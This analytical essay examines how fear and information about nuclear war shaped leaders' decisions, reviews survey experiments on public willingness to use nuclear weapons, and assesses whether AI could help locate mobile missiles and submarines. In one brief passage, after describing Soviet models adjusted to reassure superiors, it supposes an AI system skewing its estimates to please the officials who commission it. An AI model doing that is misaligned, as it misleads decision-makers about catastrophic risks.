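Dwight Eisenhower had earlier heard equally terrible figures and responded by ordering more planning. In 1958 the committee told him that a war in 1961 would kill 50 million of 179 million Americans, and 196 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies within a month. Eisenhower said that there was a human limit to the devastation people could endure and that the American attack should not get any bigger. He then asked which targets would best deter Moscow. The resulting studies led to the first comprehensive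 American plan for nuclear war.

### Brezhnev and Reagan

Leonid Brezhnev's fear is the best documented of any Soviet leader's, though most of the evidence comes from one man, General Andrian Danilevich, who spent 26 years on the Soviet General Staff and wrote much of its doctrine. He described a 1972 exercise in interviews for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon-commissioned study by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull. Danilevich had watched the exercise from beside the defence minister, Andrei Grechko. The General Staff showed Brezhnev a computer model of an American first strike using 70 percent of the US strategic arsenal. In the model, the strike reduced the Soviet armed forces to one-thousandth of their strength, killed 80 million citizens and destroyed 85 percent of industry. Radiation in the European part of the country reached several times a lethal dose.

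The exercise included the launch of three real missiles with dummy warheads, and Brezhnev was supposed to press the button. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev went pale, his hand trembled, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was really only an exercise. Danilevich gave this account twenty years after the exercise, but he had described the same trembling in an interview two years earlier.

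Brezhnev signed the first treaty limiting strategic arms that year, although the interviews don't connect it with the exercise. They do connect his fear with his withdrawal from military decisions. Danilevich said that Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions so much that he handed them to the defence minister and let him decide what forces the country needed. A new build-up began in 1975 and 1976, and according to Danilevich nobody involved considered what would happen if either side used the weapons. Fear probably made Brezhnev less likely to order a strike, but it also kept him out of decisions that would have shaped any crisis he had to manage.

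Danilevich said the soldiers concluded from the model that the side that struck first would win, and then planned for a first strike. But in an earlier interview he had said that the 1972 war plan did not envisage a nuclear offensive. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that a first strike was never official doctrine, but that hitting an enemy who was about to attack remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Whichever account is right, a vivid forecast of being struck gave Soviet planners a reason to want to strike first.

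Ronald Reagan kept a diary, so historians don't have to rely on later recollections of what he thought. On 10 October 1983 he watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it had left him greatly depressed. That autumn his defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs briefed him on the American war plan, and he called the briefing a most sobering experience. On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about attack that his government ought to tell them nobody intended one. In a speech on 16 January 1984 he called for dialogue with Moscow. The National Security Archive (2013) also quotes his reaction to intelligence about Soviet preparations for war: "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat." He wanted to meet the Soviet leaders to find out whether this was true.

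The film and the briefing probably strengthened a wish Reagan already had, as he had hated nuclear weapons for years. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had also urged him to talk to Moscow since early 1983. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that knowledge and fear moved him, and the dates fit her argument. But he still went ahead with deploying new missiles in West Germany that November, only days after the diary entry.

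### Leaders who spoke of accepting nuclear war

Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro are the usual counterexamples. *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech at the Moscow Conference* (Mao, 1957) contains the remarks that made Mao notorious. He told foreign communist leaders that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone and the whole world would become socialist. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, and Mao did not want American threats to intimidate his allies. His later conduct was more careful. China tested a bomb in 1964, promised never to use one first and built only a small force. When fighting broke out on the Soviet border in 1969, Chinese leaders came to fear a Soviet nuclear attack, and most of them left Beijing that October.

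Castro's words are harder to dismiss as bravado, because he wrote them in private during a real crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62* reported in 1990 that he had given copies of his letters to a French writer, who passed them to *Le Monde*. In his letter to Khrushchev of 26 October 1962, available in translation from the JFK Library, Castro said he expected an American attack within one to three days. If the Americans invaded Cuba, he wrote, "that would be the moment to eliminate this danger forever", as an act of legitimate self-defence.

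Castro soon complained that Khrushchev had misunderstood him. In a Soviet record held by the University of Maryland Digital Archive, he says he had meant a strike only if the United States attacked Cuba and Soviet people were dying alongside Cubans. The Soviet official present answered that Moscow had understood this condition, and that even an invasion would not justify using nuclear weapons automatically, without looking for other means. Castro evidently knew that Cubans would die. But he thought an invasion would destroy his country anyway, so in the model of deterrence, *L*, the extra loss from retaliation, was small for him even though the destruction would have been enormous.

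Twenty years later Castro apparently changed his mind. Danilevich told Hines and colleagues that Castro pressed Moscow in the early 1980s for a harder line, including nuclear strikes on the United States. The General Staff then explained what the fallout from such strikes would do to Cuba, and "this changed Castro's positions considerably." Of the cases here, this one comes closest to showing that information restrained a leader. But it depends on one Soviet general's word, with no Cuban account to compare it with, and Castro had much more to lose in peacetime than he thought he had in October 1962.

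*Cold War Statesmen Confront the Bomb* (1999) made the most systematic attempt to compare such cases. It examined ten leading figures, among them Truman, Stalin, Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Mao, to test the political scientist John Mueller's claim that nuclear weapons had been largely irrelevant because the memory of two world wars was enough to prevent a third. In the conclusion, the historian John Lewis Gaddis disagreed with Mueller. He judged that the bomb had changed how these statesmen thought about war and had played a decisive part in keeping the great powers from fighting one. The evidence that their thinking changed is strong, but there is weaker evidence that this change shaped their decisions, as Khrushchev's years of nuclear threats suggest.

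### Estimates that made nuclear war look smaller

Official analysis sometimes hid the danger from the people who had to judge it. According to Danilevich, the General Staff "buried" the results of the 1972 exercise because his superiors decided that the summary he had written would damage morale. For later studies, analysts added coefficients to the models that lowered the estimated destruction. They assumed that some warheads would fail to explode or would miss, and that fewer would burst near the ground, where explosions produce the most fallout. Danilevich said that until the early or mid-1980s, these lower estimates made nuclear war look more acceptable and made officers somewhat more willing to fight one.

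Each of these assumptions was defensible by itself, since real warheads sometimes fail or miss. An outsider checking the model would have had trouble telling an honest adjustment from one made to reassure the Politburo. An AI system could go wrong in the same way if the officials who commission it dislike its first results and keep asking for changes.

For decades, American planners understated the damage nuclear weapons would do, though no one decided to mislead. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford scholar Lynn Eden asks why US war plans counted the buildings that blast would knock down but not those that fire would burn down. For large weapons, fire could destroy roughly two to five times the area that blast would. In Eden's main example, a 300-kiloton bomb, about twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, explodes above the Pentagon and starts a single mass fire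 covering 40 to 65 square miles.

Eden's explanation begins with the bombing of Germany, where American air planners set out to wreck particular factories with high explosive and so thought of bomb damage as blast damage. After the war they hired structural engineers and drew up tables giving the pressure needed to collapse each type of building. They thought fire depended too much on the weather and the contents of buildings to be predictable, so they funded little research on it, which kept it hard to predict. By the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and others had worked out a method of estimating fire damage, but the government stopped short of adopting it.

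The committee that briefed Eisenhower in 1958 did predict that fires would burn 169,000 square miles of the United States, nearly 6 percent of the country. The National Security Archive calls this one of the few explicit references to mass fires in the committee's summaries.

Leaving fire out of damage estimates probably did little to weaken deterrent fear. Presidents were already hearing that tens of millions of Americans would die, and Kennedy would hardly have been bolder at 50 million deaths than at 100 million. The omission had a bigger effect on the size of the arsenal, because a planner who counts only blast needs more bombs to be sure of destroying a target. The error could matter more for a limited strike. A proposal to use one weapon against a headquarters on the edge of a city looks much less terrible if the estimate leaves out the burning of the city. Software that took its damage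 figures from the old tables would repeat the omission, and a president reading the result would have no reason to suspect it.

### VRYAN, a computer model that raised fear

The Soviet Union also used a computer model to judge whether the United States was about to attack. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed it in the 1970s and called it VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The main source on the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose release the National Security Archive (2015) obtained. According to the review, KGB officials told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that they could no longer assess the strategic balance without the model.

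VRYAN drew on a database of 40,000 weighted items covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60 percent, though they preferred 70. At 40 percent it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and the military would have to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45 percent.

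The reasoning behind these thresholds was poor. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive overall superiority. But a large lead in factories and currency would not protect American cities from the Soviet missiles that survived. The board estimated that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could still have delivered about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required, or roughly 1,500. That was too few for the plans but enough to destroy every large city in the United States. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in a newspaper article in September 1983 that the defender would always have enough weapons left to do unacceptable damage. By his logic, an American president had no better reason to attack at a score of 39 than at 61.

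VRYAN raised fear by treating Soviet economic decline as evidence that an enemy first strike was becoming more likely (a rising *q* in the deterrence model). It gave leaders no reason to think the Soviet Union could attack safely, so it cannot be blamed for making them complacent. Yet according to the board's executive summary, VRYAN was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. A partly redacted passage refers to such an attack within weeks of the score dropping below 40.

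The board called the extent of VRYAN's influence on the Politburo "not clear". The Politburo received monthly reports, and the board suspected that they carried weight because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans around the scores. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, was already telling a conference of its officers in May 1981 that Washington was preparing for war, so the model may have put a number on his fear more than it caused it.

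Reports from abroad then made the alarm worse. In February 1983 the KGB ordered its offices in NATO countries to look for signs of an attack and to report every two weeks even if they found nothing. Officers were to watch mobilisation plans, the movements of senior officials, and the flow of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. None of the political officers working on this in London believed an attack was close, but they sent alarming reports because Moscow kept asking for them. A lack of computing power did not cause this flaw, and a more capable system would have the same trouble if the people supplying its data knew what answer their superiors expected.

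From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the move from conventional to nuclear war. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs loaded. The advisory board concluded that some Soviet leaders had truly feared an American first strike and that the United States might have placed relations "on a hair trigger". It thought American officers reduced the danger by not responding when they noticed the Soviet alert. They made that choice on instinct, since nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be.

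Historians still argue about how close this came to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles uses Warsaw Pact archives to argue that Soviet-bloc observers were calm about the exercise and that the KGB's warning project was far from operational at the time. Danilevich remembered great tension in 1983 but denied that the General Staff had ever had a war scare, and said the KGB exaggerated military matters it did not understand. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a later head of the General Staff, did "not remember" Able Archer, according to the National Security Archive. But in a September 1984 letter published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB still said the service's most important task was not to miss a real threat of nuclear attack. The fear seems to have been real in the KGB and among some political leaders, but much weaker in the military. No one has proven a link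 between either the scores or the exercise and any decision to strike.

American analysts made the opposite mistake. In May and August 1984 they told the president that they strongly believed Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The board objected to their method more than to their conclusion. It accepted that a reasonable analyst in 1984 might have thought propaganda or a Kremlin power struggle was the most likely explanation for Soviet behaviour. But it thought the analysts should also have explained how much the United States stood to lose if it dismissed a fear that turned out to be real. A tool that reports only the most probable explanation has the same fault, even if it calculates the probability well.

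On the night of 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer began, a new Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he could not be sure. He reasoned that an American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and other officers might have caught the error, but if the report had reached Soviet leaders as a confirmed attack, they would have had perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond. Petrov avoided automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, and by his own account he relied on his knowledge of how an attack should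 look and a good deal of guessing.

### What these cases cannot show

Nobody can compare these crises with similar ones that ended in nuclear war, because there are none. If the Cuban crisis had led to a full exchange, the archives in Washington and Moscow would have been destroyed, and there might be few historians left to write about how Kennedy's caution failed. Because of this survivorship bias, the surviving record makes leaders' restraint look more dependable than it may have been.

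The length of the peace doesn't settle how high the risk of nuclear war was either. If the risk had been a steady 1 percent a year since 1945, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 44 percent (0.99 to the 81st power). At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been 92 percent. The record fits both well enough, although one risk is ten times the other. A yearly risk of 3 percent looks less likely, since the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been only about 8 percent.

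Harry Truman, the only leader to have used nuclear weapons, faced an enemy that had none to retaliate with. His decision is consistent with deterrence theory, but also with the nuclear taboo not having formed yet, so even this case can't separate the effects of fear and morality.

Fear, morality and luck all played a part in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Kennedy dreaded a nuclear war. His brother Robert also objected that bombing Cuba without warning would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse, a moral argument that would have applied even if Cuba had been defenceless. On 27 October, an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace and got out before anyone fired. An AI adviser that made Kennedy less afraid would not have answered Robert's objection or affected the lost pilot. The outcome alone doesn't show which of these factors did most to prevent a war.

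Even people close to the leaders couldn't say whether those leaders would have used nuclear weapons. Danilevich, who had watched Brezhnev's hand shake, told Hines that "in the end you might not find the man who will press that button." Later in the same conversation, he said he thought the Soviet Union would have used its weapons if deterrence had failed, especially under Khrushchev.

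## Experiments on whether knowing the effects of nuclear weapons restrains people

An experimenter can describe the same crisis to two groups of people, tell only one group what nuclear weapons would do, and compare their choices. The participants are usually members of the public filling in an online survey.

In the scenario researchers have copied most, the enemy is Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. Respondents therefore have little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Those who oppose the strike may instead pity the victims, think the strike wrong or worry about how other countries will react.

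### How many deaths people will accept

Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth designed that scenario. In an earlier study, published in 2013 with Daryl Press, they had asked people about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria and varied how likely nuclear and conventional missiles were to destroy it. About a fifth of respondents preferred nuclear missiles when both kinds were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear ones were twice as likely to.

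Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave Americans a choice closer to the one Truman faced in 1945. According to Stanford News (2017), they surveyed a representative sample in July 2015. Respondents read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship, Congress declared war and the president considered sending troops to march on Tehran. The invasion would kill 20,000 Americans. The alternative was to drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill 100,000 civilians in one version of the story and 2 million in another.

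Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that about 56 percent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 people, and about 48 percent when it would kill 2 million. But about 59 percent in both versions said they would support a president who had decided to strike. According to The Harvard Crimson (2017), Sagan told an audience at Harvard that he thought it was politically very significant that this support did not fall when the death toll was higher.

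Paul Slovic and his colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and then enlarged it for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. In the autumn of 2024 they gave 2,957 Americans versions of the Iran story with different numbers of troops at risk. When the story did not mention troop deaths, 13.8 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 14.8 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million. When a strike would save 100 soldiers, more than 20 percent supported it. When it would save 40,000, support reached 50 percent for the smaller strike and 35.9 percent for the larger.

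These figures are lower than Sagan and Valentino's, even though twice as many American lives were at stake. Opinion may have changed in nine years, but the samples also differed. Slovic's respondents were paid volunteers from an online panel, recruited in roughly equal numbers from the two main parties.

Other researchers think the Iran story exaggerates how willing people are to use the bomb. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of their studies. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reminded respondents of the ethical and legal norms against attacking civilians, support for bombing the Iranian city fell. Other surveys found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, or for using nuclear weapons first against Russia. Deterrence theory would predict this, because both countries can retaliate. But those surveys differed from the Iran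 story in other ways too, so they don't show that fear of retaliation is why support was low.

### Knowing a number and feeling it

Slovic attributes the weak effect of large death tolls to psychic numbing. The first death matters a great deal to people, but they can hardly feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million. He thinks their concern can even shrink as the death toll rises.

Much of the older evidence comes from experiments on subjects other than war. In a 2007 experiment on charity, Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein let people donate up to five dollars to relieve hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of people. When the researchers added the statistics, which were accurate and relevant, to the girl's story, donations fell most of the way back to the level for statistics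 alone.

The Iran experiments had a similar result. Slovic's team compared a strike that would cut American deaths from 8,000 to zero with one that would cut them from 20,000 to 12,000. Each would save 8,000 soldiers, but fewer people supported the second, as the theory of numbing predicts. The theory is also consistent with the near-identical support for the two strikes when few or no American lives were at risk.

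Numbing can't be the whole explanation, because some respondents wanted the deaths, and a better sense of the death toll would not restrain them. The researchers asked about eight attitudes they took as signs of a wish to punish, such as support for the death penalty. People who held at least five of them were almost five times as likely to support a strike as people who held one or none. When respondents who had chosen the smaller strike could have the larger one instead, about one in nine switched. One supporter of the larger strike wrote, "There are no civilians in a land that is a proxy terrorist state."

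Long before these experiments, Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who worked on negotiation, proposed a way to close the gap between knowing the number of deaths and feeling them. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981, he suggested putting the nuclear launch codes in a capsule implanted next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would accompany the president and carry a large butcher knife. To fire nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer by hand to get the codes. Fisher wrote that friends in the Pentagon were horrified, because having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement and "He might never push the button."

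This is hard to dismiss as an argument. The president learns nothing from the volunteer's death beyond what was in the casualty estimate, and one more death hardly changes a total in the millions. If having to kill the volunteer would still stop the president, knowing the estimate had not been enough to make the deaths feel real. Fisher's friends called this effect a distortion. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, which uses a version of the same example, argues that judgment is distorted when the deaths don't feel real, because leaders who cannot comprehend what an action would do cannot rationally weigh the harm.

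But people may refuse to stab someone because they can't kill with their own hands, even if they haven't grasped what a nuclear war would do. In the deterrence model, the volunteer increases *T*, the penalty for striking whether or not the enemy retaliates, but not the fear of retaliation. Having to kill someone first would also make it harder to retaliate, so an enemy who knew about the arrangement might be less afraid to attack. Nobody has tested the proposal, so it remains only an argument that casualty figures don't convey what a nuclear war would do.

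### Showing people the damage

Paul Ingram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tested whether telling people about nuclear winter reduces their support for using nuclear weapons. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, cools the planet and ruins harvests. This would harm the attacker's own people even if the enemy never fired back, so it is more relevant to self-preservation than the deaths of Iranian civilians are.

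In early 2023, Ingram polled 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States online. Half of each sample looked at infographics for one minute. One infographic, according to CSER's *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), showed the scale of nuclear winter estimated in a peer-reviewed paper, and Ingram told participants that scientists still disagreed about it. Everyone then read fictional news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine and said whether they would support retaliating in kind. According to IFLScience, support was 16 percent lower among Americans who had seen the infographics than among those who had not, and 13 percent lower among the British.

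These are almost certainly relative falls, and they are small in absolute terms. *Risk of nuclear winter underestimated by most people* reports support of 20.7 percent among American men and 14.1 percent among American women, or about 17 percent overall, so a relative fall of 16 percent would mean a drop from about 19 percent to 16. With some 750 Americans in each half of the sample, chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more roughly one time in eight. Chance is a less likely explanation because support fell in both countries, but the report was not peer reviewed, as ScienceAlert notes. Larger falls among American Democrats and British Conservatives made headlines, but they are weaker evidence, because a poll that divides its sample in many ways will usually find large changes in a few subgroups by chance. The infographics also covered deaths from the explosions, so nuclear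 winter may not have been what changed people's minds.

Vivid description also seems to reduce support for nuclear strikes. In a study that Smetana and colleagues also review, Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that describing the aftermath of a nuclear blast in detail reduced both the share of people who preferred a nuclear strike and the share who approved of one. The virtual-reality film *On the Morning You Wake* is about the false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. According to Inkstick, people who saw it in a headset were twice as likely to engage with nuclear policy as people who watched ordinary video. This finding concerns interest in the subject, and an interested viewer could still favour a strike.

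Accurate or vivid information probably reduces support for nuclear use, though the best-documented effect is a few percentage points. How long the effect lasts is unknown. Ingram questioned people right after they saw the infographics, whereas a president may have had the relevant briefing years before the crisis.

### A few minutes as president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation named after the card that carries a president's launch codes. The participant plays a president who learns that nuclear missiles appear to be on their way. Advisers explain that America's land-based missiles will be destroyed unless the president launches them within minutes, and present three ways to retaliate. From September to December 2021, Weiner and Kütt observed how Princeton students and policy professionals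 from Washington responded, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

Most participants launched. Kütt said in ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a reposted *Guardian* article, that the great majority had chosen one of the three options and very few had decided not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles puts the share who launched at two-thirds, which sounds lower than Kütt's description and may refer to a different group. Participants launched even after warnings that the alarm could be false. Weiner told Riles that under pressure people fall back on the habits and language they have learned, and protect military assets before human lives.

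The simulation was frightening. Richard Burt, a former American arms negotiator, said, "You walk into that simulation and come out a changed person." Most participants still chose to launch, and there was little reason to expect fear to stop them in this situation. They believed an attack was already under way, so the threat of retaliation had failed to prevent it, and they had reason to use their missiles before losing them. The simulation shows how people behave once deterrence seems to have failed. It can't show whether knowing more about the effects of nuclear weapons would have restrained them, because that would require a comparison with a group that knew less.

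The three options may have influenced people's choices as much as the fear did. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people saw only nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also saw the option "Don't launch". She told Scientific American that more people declined to launch when that option appeared, and that many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" to appear on the same page as the strikes, in the same format.

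*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports a related effect. Half the respondents first chose between the ground war and a strike that would kill 2 million people, and 27.6 percent of them chose the strike. The researchers then added a second target where a bomb would kill 100,000, and the share choosing either strike rose to 40.0 percent. Slovic and his colleagues conclude that the larger death toll made the smaller one look acceptable. That may be so, but a person can also object to killing 2 million people and accept killing 100,000 without being confused.

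The other half of the sample considered the smaller strike first, and adding the larger one barely changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 percent. Both halves ended up with the same three options and differed only in which strike they had considered first. Yet 40.0 percent of those who started with the larger strike chose to bomb, compared with 32.2 percent of those who started with the smaller one. With more than 1,200 people in each half, chance is an unlikely explanation, so considering the larger strike first seems to have made people more willing to bomb, by about eight points. That is more than double the apparent effect of Ingram's infographics. But comparing the strikes could also restrain people, and 59 respondents gave up on bombing altogether once they saw the two death tolls together.

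### Officials, legislators and soldiers

Unlike an online volunteer, a president would have advisers, some training and responsibility for the result. Press, Sagan and Valentino suggested that elites might not differ much from the public in their views on nuclear weapons. Later studies found sizeable gaps, with elites strongly averse to nuclear use even when it offered a major military advantage.

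Smetana and colleagues put the question to people closer to government. Between October 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. The employees worked on policy, though the researchers recruited them through the same online platform that Slovic used. Participants imagined being their leader's national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had attacked bases with chemical weapons, killing at least 4,700 of their country's troops. A nuclear response had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, and a conventional response had a moderate chance. The researchers varied only the result of a fictional opinion poll, in which 81 percent of the public either opposed or supported a nuclear response.

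| Participants | Likely to advise a nuclear strike if the public is opposed | Likely to advise one if the public is in favour |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The result for the parliamentarians just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, probably because there were so few of them. Even so, people with experience of government were still swayed by the wording of a page of text, and a third of the Americans would have advised a nuclear strike that the public opposed. The table also suggests that opinion polls could influence a president's advisers, so surveys of the public are useful even if ordinary citizens may be poor stand-ins for a president.

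In another scenario, North Korea had already used two of its nuclear weapons. Support for a nuclear response was higher than in the Iran scenario, and the opinion poll had less effect. The wish to answer a nuclear attack, or to destroy North Korea's remaining weapons, outweighed any fear of further retaliation. None of the scenarios varied what participants knew about the effects of nuclear weapons, so the study doesn't show whether officials would respond to that information more or less than the public does.

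Presidents also depend on other people to carry out their orders. A 2025 survey of Americans with military training, reported by UMass Amherst, found that 62 percent would allow the use of nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, and 44 percent wanted to require authorisation from someone besides the president. Support for every such limit had risen since a similar survey in July 2024. The researchers link the rise to Donald Trump's return to office, so these views may depend on who gives the orders as well as on what the weapons do.

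## How AI analysis could overstate a country's power to disarm or block an enemy

A leader who dreads nuclear retaliation can still order a strike if an analysis indicates that the enemy will be unable to retaliate. The analysis would have to be right about several things. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker must prevent the enemy from launching its missiles on warning and find and destroy its submarines. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that the attacker needs a missile defence to stop any missiles that survive. Both essays argue that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to do all of this. Most technical studies are more sceptical, though they find that AI could help with parts of it.

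### Finding mobile missiles

An attacker knows where the enemy's missile silos are, but mobile launchers are heavy trucks that can move and fire from many places. Pimpale notes that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, where a surprise attack might catch them. In a crisis the launchers would leave, and the attacker would have to track them.

AI could help find mobile missile launchers because satellites collect far more data than people can examine. Image-recognition software would search photographs and radar images for vehicles that might be launchers. Data-fusion software would then work out whether a radar contact, a radio signal and an earlier photograph came from the same vehicle. It could use the vehicle's last known position and a road map to predict where the vehicle might go, and point another satellite there. Planners would aim their missiles at the predicted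 position.

Satellite coverage has gaps. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that darkness and cloud leave cameras with a usable view of the land only about 30 percent of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it has been expensive. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost at least $33 billion to design and build, and would have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time.

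The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each, but each can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the satellites in the 2007 study could. Covering the same area would take about a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, compared with about $1 billion to add one of the larger satellites. Fetter and Sankaran still think hundreds or thousands of small radars could keep a persistent watch on the Earth's surface. MacDonald simulated the tracking of launchers by radar in a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, and found that it would take 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

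Trucks carrying missiles can move between satellite passes, even when the passes are frequent. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes an optimistic argument in which satellites pass over the roads every 24 minutes, and drones and other aircraft help fill the gaps. Without those aircraft, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour would cover 16 kilometres between passes.

The enemy can also disguise its launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the Soviet Union worked in the 1980s on a mobile missile whose launcher looked exactly like a common goods truck, hundreds of thousands of which were on Soviet roads. Suppose a country hides 200 launchers among 300,000 ordinary trucks, and a program flags 95 percent of the launchers but also 1 percent of the trucks. It will flag 190 launchers and 3,000 trucks, so only about 6 percent of the vehicles on its target list will be launchers. These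 detection rates are optimistic, because Fetter and Sankaran think the best satellite images could not have distinguished the Soviet launcher from a truck. They add that generative AI could produce fake radio traffic for hundreds of decoy transmitters.

A mobile launcher is also hard to hit even after an attacker has found it. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and the United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive new target information in flight because it fears an enemy would interfere. An attacker would therefore have to bombard everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several warheads, and perhaps a dozen, for a launcher confined to one road, and several dozen for one that can use other roads or drive off-road.

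Li concludes in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* that China's DF-31 missiles might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, but that fairly simple countermeasures could prevent persistent tracking. MacDonald likewise found that cheap or existing countermeasures would defeat radar satellites. AI may improve an attacker's guesses about where the launchers are, but these studies give no reason to think it could provide a complete and reliable list.

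### Detecting submarines

Navies search for submerged submarines mainly by listening, since light and radar hardly penetrate seawater. Passive sonar picks up the sounds of a submarine's machinery with underwater microphones. AI can help separate those sounds from the noise of the sea and other ships, and combine faint detections from many sensors. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, describes how search software simulates many paths the submarine could have taken, gives each a probability and updates it as new signals arrive. But passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones, so an attacker might be very confident of a submarine's path without realising that it is following the wrong submarine.

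The best recent assessment, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines will emerge in the coming decades. A shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which satellite radar might detect if operators already knew where to look. But Fetter and Sankaran report that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres raises no detectable waves.

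Geography and climate also help submarines hide. Stefanick (2025) notes that American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in, and that hunting them would be enormously expensive and the result highly uncertain. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that in most areas climate change is shortening the range at which sonar can detect submarines.

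A Chinese study from August 2025 sounds much more alarming. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that engineers led by Meng Hao had designed an AI system to hunt submarines using the water's temperature and saltiness and data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar. According to DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), the system found its target in about 95 percent of computer simulations.

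But RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* points out that the simulations assumed several layers of linked sensors, and presumably detailed knowledge of how the target sounds. China might build such a network in nearby waters or narrow straits, but would struggle to do so across the open Pacific. *Statement for the Record* (Erickson, 2026) similarly finds that China is getting better at detecting submarines inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, but that its ability remains much more limited beyond it. The 95 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of China's chance of finding a missile submarine on patrol far from the Chinese coast.

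Some researchers expect the sea to become much less safe for missile submarines. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding them may become impossible. Asia Times cites a forecast by a specialist named Stupples that AI could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s. In a paper on international security, OpenAI considers a scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Nobody has shown that this will happen, but if it did, a judgement about the "coming decades" could be out of date within a few years.

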